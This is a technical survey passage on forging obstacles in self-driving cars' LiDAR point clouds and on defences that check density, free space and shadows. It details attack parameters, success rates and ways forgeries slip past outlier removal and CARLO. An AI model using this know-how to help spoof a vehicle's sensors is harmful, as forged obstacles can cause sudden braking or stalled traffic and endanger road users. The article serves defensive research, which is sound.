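# Detecting spoofed obstacles in LiDAR point clouds from local geometric structure

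## How a LiDAR point cloud is made and how an obstacle can be forged in it

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser pulses. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR sensor on the roof to find the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around them. The sensor produces a point cloud, a set of points in three-dimensional space, and a neural network called an object detector turns the cloud into a list of objects. Since 2019, security researchers have shown that an attacker can alter the cloud so that the detector reports a car on an empty stretch of road. The vehicle may then brake hard unnecessarily or remain stopped at a green light.

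An appearing attack adds a forged obstacle, such as a car that is not there, to the point cloud, whereas other attacks hide a real obstacle. One group of defences examines small parts of each reported obstacle and checks whether a solid object at that distance could have produced that number of points in that shape. This check relies on how a LiDAR samples its surroundings.

### From laser pulse to point cloud

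The sensor sends out a short infrared pulse and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice, so an echo that arrives after time t comes from a surface at distance r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and r is the depth of the point. An echo from 10 metres away takes about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the measured surface by 15 centimetres. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, calls this method direct time of flight and describes it as the most common LiDAR technology.

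The distance r and the direction of the pulse together give the surface's position. If the pulse left at azimuth θ (the horizontal angle) and elevation φ (the vertical angle), the surface lies at x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ and z = r sin φ. Each recorded echo, or return, becomes one point with three coordinates and an intensity, the strength of the light that came back.

A rotating LiDAR holds a vertical stack of lasers, and each laser traces one scan line as the unit turns. The Velodyne VLP-16, used in much of the early attack work, has 16 lasers, and larger sensors have 64 or 128. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports that the VLP-16's lines are 2 degrees apart over a vertical range of 30 degrees, and that the sensor takes a measurement every 0.1 to 0.4 degrees along each line. Because the angles between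 rays are fixed, the gaps between points widen with distance. On a VLP-16, neighbouring lines are about 24 centimetres apart at 7 metres and 1.4 metres apart at 40 metres. About six lines hit a car 1.5 metres tall at 7 metres, but only one hits it at 40 metres.

Each ray ends at the first solid surface in its path. According to *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, a ray from a 64-line mechanical LiDAR yields at most one point, so the sensor records nothing behind that surface. It records a car directly ahead as a thin shell of points covering the rear panel and perhaps one side. Only a few pulses slip through, so the far side of the car and the road beyond it have almost no points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) report that a fully visible car 5 to 8 metres ahead produces around 2,000 points, spread over about 15 degrees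 of azimuth. Their figures come from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings used as a standard test for detectors.

Real point clouds deviate from this geometry. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that a surface that absorbs the pulse or lets it through sends nothing back, so the LiDAR treats the space as empty. Reflective surfaces can cause false readings, and rain, fog and snow disturb the measurement. A test for forged obstacles has to tolerate these errors in scans of real obstacles.

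### From points to boxes

An object detector converts the cloud into labelled boxes, each with a confidence score. Three detectors recur in the research on forged obstacles: PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on defending detectors against appearing attacks, describes the stages they share. PointPillars works in a single stage. It divides the space into vertical columns, computes features from the points in each column and arranges them in a flat map seen from above. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, then predicts boxes and categories from the map. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN work in two stages. The first proposes rough boxes, and the second collects the features around each proposal and fixes the final box and category. All three detectors discard boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, so an attacker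 who wants a forged car in the output has to raise the confidence of one box above it. Xiao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for PointPillars and PointRCNN and at 0.7 for PV-RCNN.

### What an attacker puts into the cloud

Laser spoofing adds points that no surface produced. The attacker shines laser pulses into the sensor, which records them as echoes, and the timing of the pulses determines the depth at which the false points appear. The attacker can add only a limited number of points over a limited width. Cao and colleagues could place about 100 points, about 60 of them stable, across 8 degrees of azimuth. Sun and colleagues reached 200 points across 10 degrees with improved equipment. Both attacks produced far fewer points than a real car returns at close range.

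An attacker can also forge an obstacle with a specially shaped physical object. Every return from the object is genuine, but the attacker has optimised its shape so that the detector mistakes this small object for a car and draws a far larger, mostly empty box around it.

A mirror also produces genuine returns, but they appear in the wrong place. It deflects the LiDAR's pulses onto a real object, and the echoes return along the same path. Because the sensor computes positions as if the light had travelled in a straight line, a displaced copy of the object, called a phantom, appears behind the mirror.

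The methods also differ in cost, visibility and whether the attacker must be active during the attack. In *SoK*, a systematic review of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) sort LiDAR spoofing into laser projection, shape manipulation and object placement. They put laser projection in their highest cost class, above $1,000, and note that people in the vehicle would not notice it. The other two methods cost between $100 and $1,000 and use portable objects that a person could see. The attacker must operate a laser during the attack but can leave an object in place beforehand.

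### The first forged cars

Researchers took some years to learn how to place false points near a vehicle. According to *Shadow-Catcher* (2020), a paper on detecting forged obstacles, the earliest spoofers could not create an object closer than 20 metres, and a later one placed 10 points at up to 12 metres. It was still unclear whether so few points would affect a detector.

Cao and colleagues studied that question using Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. They aimed to forge an obstacle about 5 metres in front of the vehicle, near enough to force an immediate decision. They recorded spoofed points from a real VLP-16 indoors, then used software to merge them into scans that the Apollo team had collected on roads in Sunnyvale, California.

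Cao and colleagues tested blind injection by replaying the recorded points unchanged, then replaying them at 100 different angles around the vehicle, and finally injecting 100 random patterns of 160 points each at depths of 4 to 6 metres. Apollo detected no obstacle in any of these trials. The researchers suspected that the points were too few and covered too narrow an angle to resemble a car.

They then assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the model's structure and parameters. An optimisation algorithm rotated, shifted and stretched the spoofed points to raise the network's scores at the chosen position. A plain search often got stuck in poor solutions, so they started it from many positions. Over 300 scans, and averaged across sets of 20, 40 and 60 points, this raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the most they could place reliably, the rate reached about 75%.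 Apollo classified every forged obstacle as a vehicle, although the attack did not target any particular category. In Apollo's simulator, one such obstacle made a vehicle travelling at 43 km/h stop within a second.

The local geometry of a forged obstacle can include real ground points as well as spoofed ones. When Cao and colleagues forged a car with 20 spoofed points, the obstacle Apollo detected contained 283 points. The rest were ordinary reflections from the ground, which Apollo had grouped with the spoofed points because its flat input map loses much of the height information.

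The result covered only one detector and required full knowledge of it, and nobody had aimed a laser at a moving car. Sun and colleagues later took 20 optimised point sets that fooled a newer version, Apollo 5.0, and found that none of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN. They also found that blind injection, which had failed in the earlier study, did much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other two detectors, so its earlier failure did not generalise either.

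Sun and colleagues were puzzled that a network would accept 60 points as a car when a real car at that distance has around 2,000. Their explanation was that real cars often return few points, either because another car partly hides them or because they are far away, where the rays have spread. A useful detector must recognise cars in both cases. They suspected that it would also accept similarly sparse points as a car in places where no real car could look like that.

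To test this, they cut the points of 200 cars out of KITTI, 100 partly hidden and 100 more than 30 metres away, and moved each set to an open position 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN each detected all 200 cars. The confidence scores changed by less than 10% for 99.5% of the hidden cars and by less than 7.5% for 99.5% of the distant ones. All three detectors identified a car from one set of only 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide.

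According to Sun and colleagues, the first result occurs because detectors learn to draw a whole box around the visible part of an object but do not learn that something in front must be hiding the rest. The second occurs because engineers build detectors to treat a car the same way wherever it stands. Both explanations fit the data, and neither depends on a flaw specific to one network.

Sun and colleagues used this finding to build an attack that needs no access to the detection model. They took sparse point sets from real KITTI cars, or generated similar ones from a computer model of a car, and placed them close to the victim in about 15,000 recorded scans. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, and beyond 80 points the success rate levelled off at around 85%. More accurate detectors were, if anything, easier to fool. In attacks on versions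 of PointPillars and PointRCNN saved during training, the success rate rose along with the detector's accuracy.

Retraining on examples of the attack helped only a little. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, while accuracy on the hardest real cars, such as heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10%. This is a good reason to check the detector's output separately, and most later defences do this.

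These success rates come almost entirely from points that the researchers added in software. Sun and colleagues produced two of their patterns, of 140 and 47 points, with a real laser in the laboratory and inserted the recordings into KITTI scans. These attacks succeeded in 87.7% of cases on Apollo 5.0, 98.1% on PointPillars and 74.9% on PointRCNN. Two patterns are little more than a proof of concept, and the equipment could position points only to within about 10 centimetres.

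### Three test attacks and the measures of success

Later work needed a common set of attacks, so Xiao and colleagues assembled three from the existing literature and named them. The names are useful because a defence's test results depend heavily on which attack it faced.

"Baseline" adapts the method of Cao and colleagues to work on detectors other than Apollo's. It scatters points at random in a chosen zone, then adjusts them along the gradient of the detector's confidence score, which requires white-box access. "Physical" is the attack of Sun and colleagues, which moves the points of a real but partly hidden car to a position near the victim and requires no knowledge of the model. Despite the name, Xiao and colleagues ran it in software. "Roadside" comes from Yang and colleagues, who in 2021 optimised the shape of a small object, 3D-printed it, and got a detector to report it as a car.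 Xiao and colleagues used the optimised points without printing the object, and tested this attack only on PointRCNN, the detector for which Yang's group had mainly designed it.

In their threat model, an attacker can add at most 200 points per scan, at any location and with any intensity, and the forged car is expected to stand 5 to 10 metres from the victim. This gives the attacker more freedom of placement than a real spoofer has, since a real one must put its points along the sensor's rays. The 200-point cap, however, reflects the equipment of 2020.

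Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the forged obstacle appears in the system's output. A defence should lower the ASR, but the rate with a defence means little unless it is compared with the rate without one, because some attacks rarely fool a given detector in the first place.

The other measures show what happens to ordinary detection. They start from intersection over union, the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area or volume that they cover together. Xiao and colleagues count a reported object as a true positive if it overlaps a real object of the same category by more than 0.5, measured on the ground plane, and as a false positive otherwise. A real object that the detector misses is a false negative. Then:

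precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off. Xiao and colleagues take eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and average the best precision available at each level or above it:

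AP = (1/11) Σ max P(r′), with r = 0, 0.1, …, 1 and r′ ≥ r

where P(r′) is the precision at recall r′. AP figures from different papers do not compare directly. For undisturbed scans Xiao and colleagues report an AP of 72.34% for PointPillars on cars, while Sun and colleagues report 76.87% for cars of moderate difficulty, using a three-dimensional overlap of 0.7 as the criterion.

"Positive" means something different when a paper evaluates the defence by itself. In *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023), which detects forgeries by comparing successive scans, a positive is an object that the defence flags as forged. The true positive rate is then the share of forged obstacles that the defence catches, and the false positive rate is the share of real obstacles that it wrongly flags. A real car that the defence rejects is therefore a false positive for the defence, but a false negative when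 calculating the detector's recall.

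## How real and forged obstacles differ in local shape and point density

A defence can catch forgeries without rejecting real cars only if the two differ in something it can measure. Xiao and colleagues rely on two differences. They argue that in cars forged by known attacks, small parts have the wrong shape and the car as a whole has too few points for its distance. They ran a pilot study on KITTI for each claim, and the evidence on density is much stronger than the evidence on shape.

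### Measuring a difference in shape

Xiao and colleagues base their argument about shape on the attacker's goal, which is a high confidence score for one box. That score describes the box as a whole, so the attacker has no incentive to get each bumper or wheel right. They also draw on earlier work on detectors, which suggested that one small part of a real object can be enough to predict the object's category and box. If so, a wrong part should be recognisable too.

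To put a number on "wrong", they used two distances between sets of points. The version of the Chamfer distance that they cite comes from *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* and runs in one direction. For each point of the forged car, it takes the nearest point of the real car, squares the distance between them, and averages the results. With R for the points of the real car and F for those of the forged car:

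C(R, F) = (1/|F|) Σ min ‖p − q‖²

The sum is over all points p in F, the minimum is over all points q in R, and |F| is the number of forged points. Because the distances are squared, a stray point 1 metre off the surface counts a hundred times as much as one 10 centimetres off.

Many researchers use a symmetric version instead. The formula in *GeoCD* (2025), a paper on comparing point clouds, adds a second average that runs from R back to F. According to *DiffCD* (2024), a paper on fitting surfaces to points, the one-sided distance can be misleadingly small even when two shapes differ greatly, because it ignores any point that is not the nearest neighbour of a point in the other shape. For example, sixty forged points lying exactly on the real car's bumper would score zero, although the rest of the car is missing.

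The k-nearest-neighbour distance replaces the single nearest point with the k nearest ones. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, defined it within a single cloud. They averaged the squared distances from each point to its k closest neighbours and penalised large values, so that their altered objects stayed smooth enough to 3D-print. The pilot study needs a distance between two clouds, and the natural adaptation is to look for the k neighbours of each forged point among the points of the real car:

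K(R, F) = (1/|F|) Σ (1/k) Σ ‖p − q‖²

The inner sum runs over the k points q in R nearest to p. With k = 1, this reduces to the Chamfer distance.

### One real car against 1,000 forged ones

Xiao and colleagues drew one real car at random from KITTI's training set and compared it with 1,000 cars forged by the Baseline, Physical and Roadside attacks. They moved each car into its own coordinate system and turned all of them to face the same way, so that the position of a car on the road played no part. Then they cut the space into pillars, vertical columns with equal bases. If Fⱼ is the set of forged points in pillar j, m is the number of pillars with points in them, and D is either of the two distances, their three measures are:

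global difference = D(R, F)

average local difference = (1/m) Σ D(R, Fⱼ)

half-maximum local difference = the mean of the ⌈m/2⌉ largest values of D(R, Fⱼ)

Here ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of pillars, rounded up. The average local difference, measured by Chamfer distance, was larger than the global difference for 55.7% of the forged cars, and the half-maximum local difference was larger for 87.4%. The figures for k-nearest-neighbour distance were 54.5% and 87.5%. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which compare two distributions, gave p-values below 10⁻¹¹. Using several other real cars as R gave similar results. The researchers concluded that a defender can use local features to tell forged cars from real ones.

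### How much of the gap comes from the measure

This comparison measures the one-way distance from each pillar of the forged car to the whole real car. If a bumper is forged well, its points lie close to points on the real bumper, and the rest of the real car doesn't affect the score. A symmetric distance would also measure from every point on the real car back to the pillar, so even a perfect copy would score badly because much of the real car is far from any one small pillar.

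The one-way distance has a different consequence, however. If pillar j holds nⱼ of the n forged points, then

D(R, F) = Σ (nⱼ/n) D(R, Fⱼ)

so the global difference is an average of the same pillar values that go into the average local difference. It weights each pillar by its number of points, whereas the average local difference gives every pillar the same weight. The local figure is therefore larger exactly when pillars with few points tend to fit worse than pillars with many. A few stray points in a pillar of their own are enough to cause this. A real car of another model, with a longer boot or a protruding mirror, could easily show the same pattern, and 55.7% is in any case not far above half.

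The half-maximum figure is less impressive than it looks, because it keeps only the worst-fitting half of the pillars and so can never be smaller than the average local difference. Suppose a forged car has 100 points in four pillars, divided 40, 30, 20 and 10, with Chamfer distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 square metres. The global difference is 0.037, the average local difference 0.050 and the half-maximum 0.075. If the distances are reversed, so that the fullest pillar fits worst, the global difference rises to 0.063. This is above the average local difference but still below the half-maximum, neither of which has changed. The global difference could exceed the half-maximum only if most of the points were in the worst-fitting pillars. Much of the 87.4% may therefore result from how the half-maximum is calculated. The same reasoning applies to the k-nearest-neighbour distance, which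 is also an average over forged points, and this probably helps explain why the two distances gave such similar percentages.

The tiny p-values do not strengthen the evidence, because they come from comparing the local differences of forged cars with the global differences of the same forged cars. With 1,000 values in each group, a gap of about 16 percentage points between the two cumulative curves is enough to produce a p-value of 10⁻¹¹.

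The study needed a control group of real cars, but Xiao and colleagues report none. If they had compared 1,000 other real cars with the reference car in the same way, the two percentages would have shown whether forged cars stand out. Changing the reference car does not provide a control, because all the cars compared with it are still forged.

They also pooled the three attacks, which differ in local shape. Baseline's scattered points should form the wrong local shapes, whereas each small part of a Physical forgery has the shape of a real car part. The pooled figures therefore do not show which attack produced the gap. The researchers then built a defence that tests the idea more directly, the local objectness predictor (LOP), which classifies single pillars and must distinguish parts of real objects from everything else.

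### How many points a car should return

The difference in density rests on firmer ground, because it follows from the fixed angles between a LiDAR's rays. Let Δθ be the horizontal step between neighbouring rays and Δφ the vertical step, both in radians. On a flat surface that faces the sensor at depth r, neighbouring points lie rΔθ apart horizontally and rΔφ apart vertically. A surface of width w and height h then returns about

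N ≈ (w / rΔθ)(h / rΔφ) = wh / (r² Δθ Δφ)

points. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a work on orchard robots that also navigate by LiDAR, estimates the points on a rectangle in the same way, as the vertical count times the horizontal count.

At a depth of 7 metres, a LiDAR with a horizontal step of 0.2° (0.00349 radians) and a vertical step of 0.4° (0.00698 radians) records points 2.4 centimetres apart horizontally and 4.9 centimetres apart vertically. The rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would therefore span about 74 columns and 31 rows, or roughly 2,300 points. This is close to the roughly 2,000 points that Sun and colleagues give for a nearby KITTI car, even though a real car has windows and curved edges.

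These steps approximate the sensor behind KITTI. Geiger, Lenz and Stiller recorded the data with a Velodyne HDL-64E, which has 64 beams spread over 26.8°, turns ten times a second and collects about 1.3 million points per second. Each beam records about 2,000 points per turn, or one every 0.18°, and the beams are on average about 0.43° apart. The same description lists an angular resolution of 0.09°, but with that step the formula would predict about 5,000 points for the car at 7 metres, more than twice the number found. The point rate is therefore a better guide to the horizontal spacing.

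A forgery of 200 points at 7 metres has about 9% of the 2,261 points that the formula predicts. A real car would return 200 points at 7 × √(2,261/200), or about 24 metres. The 60 points that Cao and colleagues spoofed would suit a car at 43 metres. *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction* (2020) describes a car at that distance in a KITTI scan as barely distinguishable.

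### The same car on a 16-beam sensor

Sun and colleagues measured their limit of 200 points on a VLP-16, not on the 64-beam sensor whose scans they attacked. With the VLP-16's vertical step of 2° and the horizontal step kept at 0.2°, the expected counts for the same car rear are five times lower:

| Depth | Steps of 0.2° and 0.4° (like KITTI's sensor) | Steps of 0.2° and 2.0° (16 beams) |
|---|---|---|
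| 7 m | 2,260 | 450 |
| 10 m | 1,110 | 220 |
| 15 m | 490 | 100 |
| 24 m | 190 | 40 |
| 43 m | 60 | 12 |

The 16-beam figures are averages. Beyond about 20 metres, only one or two scan lines hit the car, so the actual point count changes sharply when a line moves on or off it.

On the 16-beam VLP-16, a forged car with 200 points at 7 metres has 44% of the points a real car would return, a count that would be normal at 10 or 11 metres. At the sensor's coarsest horizontal step, 0.4°, a real car at 7 metres would return only about 225 points, so the forgery would have almost as many. The researchers measured the spoofer on this sensor, so their result doesn't show how many points the same equipment could place on a 64-beam sensor, which takes more readings across the same angle. The shortage of points also depends on the attacker's equipment. Xiao and colleagues noted in their conference slides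 that a newer spoofer had reached 2,500 points.

### Density and depth in KITTI

For their second pilot study, Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 real cars from KITTI and 1,000 forged cars from the same three attacks. They calculated each car's point density (the number of points inside its box divided by the box's volume) and plotted it against depth. The density of the real cars fell with distance. The density of the forged cars seemed unrelated to distance, and many forged cars were both close and sparse, which real cars seldom are. Unlike the study of shape, this one compares forged cars with real ones directly.

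It makes sense that the forged cars' point counts show no trend with distance, because they depend on how many points the attacker can inject. An attacker limited to 200 points has 200 at both 5 and 10 metres, whereas a real car, whose point count is determined by optics, returns four times as many points at 5 metres as at 10.

The researchers call this relation the depth-density law and describe it as "inimitable". They cite *lidar 101*, an introduction for coastal managers from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, though the law follows directly from the geometry of the rays. An attacker with enough well-placed points could still satisfy it, and the researchers limit their claim to existing technology.

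The paper also states that the density of real cars is approximately inversely proportional to their depth, but the derivation gives a steeper fall. A car's box has the same volume at any depth, so its density must fall with the square of the depth, as N does. *Pattern-Aware Data Augmentation for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2021) turns a KITTI car recorded at 15 metres into one at 30 metres by deleting every other scan line and then thinning out the points in the remaining lines. Halving the points in both directions leaves a quarter of them, which matches the inverse square.

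Xiao and colleagues report no fitted curve, so "inversely proportional" may only mean that point density falls as distance rises. Real data could also fall off more slowly than the inverse square predicts, because partly hidden cars lower the density at short range and distant cars with only a handful of points may never receive a label. The difference between the two laws is still large for anyone writing a test by hand. Starting from 2,260 points at 7 metres, a simple inverse law predicts 565 points at 28 metres, while the inverse square predicts 141. A test built on the simple inverse would flag an ordinary car at 28 metres as too sparse.

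### Where hidden cars and forged cars overlap

With the right correction for distance, a single threshold could in principle work at every range. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* multiplies point density by a factor that compensates for distance before applying a threshold. For cars, the corresponding quantity is N × r², where N is the number of points and r is the distance in metres. On the KITTI-like sensor, this is about 111,000 for a fully visible car rear at any distance and 9,800 for a 200-point forgery at 7 metres.

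The expected value also depends on the type of object. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a set of roadside sensor measurements, found that SUVs return more points than ordinary cars, especially at medium and long range, and that a bicycle at about 20 metres returns about as many as a car at 40. Since the number of points falls with the square of distance, this implies that the bicycle has roughly a quarter of the car's surface visible to the sensor. A test can allow for these differences by setting a separate expected value for each category.

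Partly hidden cars are harder to allow for. If another vehicle hides nine-tenths of a car's rear at 7 metres, the car returns about 230 points, only slightly more than the forgery. In the plot by Xiao and colleagues, such cars fall in the same region of small depth and low density as the forged ones. Noise in the scans and imprecise attack equipment make real and forged cars even harder to tell apart.

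No single threshold separates real cars from forged ones in that region. On the KITTI-like sensor, a test that rejects every car with less than 10% of its expected points will catch the 200-point forgery, but it will also reject any real car that is more than 90% hidden. On the 16-beam sensor, the threshold must be above 44% to catch the forgery, so the test also rejects real cars that are little more than half hidden. Such a car could be pulling out from behind a parked van a few metres ahead. Because of this overlap, Xiao and colleagues had a network learn the relation from data.

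Comparing point density in smaller parts of the box, such as pillars, can distinguish some real and forged cars that have nearly the same density overall. When a van hides most of a real car at 7 metres, the points on the visible strip are still 2.4 by 4.9 centimetres apart, and the rest of the box is empty. If a forger spreads 200 points evenly over the whole rear of a fake car, the gaps are about 12 centimetres everywhere. If the forger instead packs the points as tightly as they would be on a real surface, 200 points at 7 metres cover only a strip 16 centimetres wide and as high as the car.

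Sun and colleagues name two physical rules that these forgeries break. Sparse, evenly spread points violate intra-occlusion, because a solid surface would leave no wide gaps. A narrow strip of a car in the open violates inter-occlusion, because nothing in front hides the rest of the car.

Their own attack can break either rule, depending on where the copied points come from. The points of a half-hidden car at 20 metres lie about 7 by 14 centimetres apart. When the attacker moves them to 7 metres, they keep that spacing, so their local density is an eighth of what it should be. The researchers also shifted each point onto the nearest sensor ray, but this does not fill the gaps. If the copied car already stood at 7 metres and the attacker only moves its points sideways into an empty lane, their shape and spacing match those of a real car. Only the absence of an obstacle in front of the car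 reveals this forgery, and a test that uses only the points inside the box cannot detect that absence.

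## Hand-written tests: outliers, empty space, shadows and motion

Most early defences against forged obstacles apply a fixed rule and compare the result with a threshold. Some clean the point cloud before it reaches the object detector. Others check whether the space inside each box the detector reports, the ground behind it or the preceding scans are consistent with a solid object.

### Outlier removal and random sampling

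Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. *DUP-Net* (2018) used it as the first step in protecting networks that classify single shapes, such as a vase or a flower pot. For each point pᵢ, SOR averages the distances to its k nearest neighbours q:

dᵢ = (1/k) Σ ‖pᵢ − q‖

It then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole cloud. The version that Xiao and colleagues ran on driving scans keeps a point if dᵢ lies between μ − ασ and μ + ασ, with α = 1.1. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) gives only the upper limit, μ + ασ. The lower limit probably matters little in driving scans, because a few very isolated points make σ large, and once σ exceeds μ/1.1 the lower limit is negative and removes nothing.

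SOR works best on forged points that are widely scattered. A compact forgery passes because SOR compares it with the whole scan instead of with real objects at the same depth. On the KITTI-like sensor, 200 points spread over the rear of a car at 7 metres lie about 12 centimetres apart. Neighbouring points along a scan line on a real car at 35 metres are just as far apart, so this spacing is normal for the scan. If the attacker packs the points more tightly, dᵢ falls towards the values typical of nearby surfaces. With k = 2, one of the settings that Xiao and colleagues tried, any three forged points close together keep one another's averages low.

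After SOR, *DUP-Net* uses an upsampling network to add points, because removing outliers leaves the cloud sparser, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) explains. This repairs the shape of a vase with a few displaced points. But it could make a forged car harder to detect, since the new points would fill the gaps that reveal the forgery.

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random, regardless of their position. It is a useful baseline because a rule that does no better does not detect anything specific to forgeries. Xiao and colleagues keep each point with a probability of 0.5, which would remove about half the points from real cars and forgeries alike. A forgery of 200 points would still have about 100, and the attack by Sun and colleagues succeeded more than 80% of the time with only 60.

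The experiments set M = 500. This is probably the number of points deleted, because PointRCNN kept its usual accuracy on undisturbed scans and could hardly have done so with only 500 points left. Deleting 500 points from a scan of roughly 100,000 removes about one point from a 200-point forgery.

### Empty space inside the box

Sun and colleagues based their defence, CARLO, on the two occlusion rules that their attack breaks. CARLO examines the detector's output, so it can be added to an existing detector without retraining it.

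Its more precise test, free space detection, uses the fact that a laser ray has crossed only air on its way to the point it hits. CARLO divides the space around a reported box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and follows each ray from the sensor to its end point. It marks every cube on the path as free and treats all others as occupied. The free-space ratio of the box is then:

f = free cubes in the box / all cubes in the box

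A real car's rear panel stops the rays before they reach most of the cubes behind it, so f is small. If the car is a sparse forgery, most rays pass between the false points and hit the road further on, which makes f large.

Sun and colleagues measured f for real cars in KITTI's training set and for 600 forged cars rendered from a computer model. The two distributions did not overlap, even allowing for imprecise boxes, and the researchers set the threshold midway between them. Tracing the rays was slow, taking about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, which is comparable to the running time of a detector.

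They therefore added a faster test, laser penetration detection, which only counts points. It takes all the rays that point towards the box and sorts their end points into those in front of the box, inside it and behind it:

g = points behind / (points in front + points inside + points behind)

On the KITTI-like sensor, about 2,260 rays would hit the rear of a real car at 7 metres. Each spoofed point replaces one real return, so if a fake car has 200 points, about 2,060 rays pass through it. If all of them return from something behind the fake car, g is 0.91, compared with close to zero for a real car.

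This test takes about 5 milliseconds per box, but it is less reliable. With boxes from a detector, the values for real and forged cars overlapped because ground points fell on the wrong side of the box's edges. CARLO therefore accepts a box if g is below every value measured for a forgery, rejects it if g is above every value measured for a real car, and traces the rays only for the boxes in between. The average time falls to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, which implies that only about one box in thirty needs the slow test.

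CARLO reduced the mean success rate of the attack by Sun and colleagues to about 5.5% across Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN. It caught around 95% of the forged cars, and at least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were forged. The real cars it wrongly rejected were all at least 40 metres away. Accuracy on real cars rose slightly, from 76.87% to 78.60% AP for PointPillars at moderate difficulty, because CARLO also removed some of the detector's ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle. The forgeries it missed mostly had badly fitting boxes, which shifted f and g towards the values of real cars.

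Part of this success may come from the choice of attacks. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds using forged cars from the same rendering program that produced many of the test attacks. They also ran Cao and colleagues' optimised attack against Apollo 5.0, and CARLO cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 5%. That attack tends to lift the forged points slightly off the ground, which isolates them and makes the forgery easier to recognise.

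Both tests become weaker as the attacker adds points. With 1,500 well-placed points in the example above, only 760 rays would pass through, and g would fall to 0.34. Sun and colleagues write that at about 1,500 points, a defence working from the point cloud arguably cannot tell a spoofed obstacle from a real one, and they consider it safer for the vehicle to brake.

### Why CARLO fails on pedestrians and cyclists

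An attacker needs far fewer points to imitate a person than a car. *Shadow-Catcher* reports that KITTI's labelled boxes at depths of 5 to 10 metres contain an average of 2,040 points for cars, 651 for cyclists and 455 for pedestrians. An attacker who spoofs 200 points therefore produces about a tenth of the average for a car but nearly half of the average for a pedestrian.

A pedestrian's box is also small. At 0.8 by 0.6 by 1.7 metres, it holds about 50 of CARLO's cubes, while a car's box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres holds about 690. A few dozen points can occupy most of the cubes in the pedestrian's box, which leaves little free space to measure.

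Shadow-Catcher tested both parts of CARLO on pedestrians. It compared the g values of 200 pedestrians forged 6 metres from the vehicle with those of real ones, and the two groups overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. For the free-space test, it placed the points of 60 real pedestrians at 6 metres, once in full and once thinned to 60 points each. Most of the pedestrians in both groups had an f of exactly zero, so a rule that flags objects full of free space would have accepted them.

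Xiao and colleagues later used CARLO as a baseline for the LOP, but its low scores there should be read with some caution. They describe the free-space test as checking which cubes contain points, whereas the original checks which cubes a ray has crossed. The interior of a real car contains hardly any points, so it would count as free under their description but not under the original test. They also ran CARLO's two tests separately.

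### Teaching the detector about occlusion

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues proposed sequential view fusion (SVF), a redesigned detector that learns from occlusion instead of applying a rule. It projects the cloud into the front view, the scene as it appears from the sensor. In this view, a partly hidden car lies directly beside the object that hides it, and the points of a sparse forgery are scattered among returns from the background. A segmentation network gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle, and an ordinary detector takes the points and these scores as input. Two earlier designs that merged the front view with other views remained easy to fool because the three-dimensional features dominated the result.

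SVF reduced the mean attack success rate to 2.3%. However, it requires retraining the whole detector and slightly lowers accuracy, from 76.87% to 74.12% AP for PointPillars at moderate difficulty.

### The shadow behind an object

Shadow-Catcher checks each reported object for a shadow, the empty region behind a solid object such as a car or pedestrian. Before building the system, its developers inspected 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found shadows behind 597 of 607 objects, including 41 of 45 pedestrians. The objects without shadows stood directly in front of another object.

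To predict where the shadow should fall, Shadow-Catcher draws a line from the sensor through each corner of the box, as seen from above. The two outermost lines form the sides of the region. Its length follows from similar triangles. If the sensor stands at height H, the object has height h and its far edge lies at distance d, the shadow extends a further

l = d × h / (H − h)

along the ground. With a sensor 1.8 metres up and a car 1.5 metres tall whose far edge is 10 metres away, l is 50 metres. For an object as tall as the sensor, the formula has no finite solution and the shadow continues to the end of the sensor's range.

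The region has to be shallow as well as narrow, because tree branches, road signs and taller objects can return points above the ground behind a real car. The developers tried heights from 10 to 60 centimetres and got the best results by counting only points within 20 centimetres of the ground.

Even a real shadow is rarely completely empty, so Shadow-Catcher weights each point by its position. Let s be the point's relative distance from the front of the shadow, from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end. Let c be its relative distance from the centre line, from 0 on the line to 1 at the side. With a parameter α that sets how quickly the weights fall, the weights are:

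w(s) = 0.5^(s/α) and w(c) = 0.5^(c/α)

Shadow-Catcher multiplies the two weights for each point, averages the products over all points in the region and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1:

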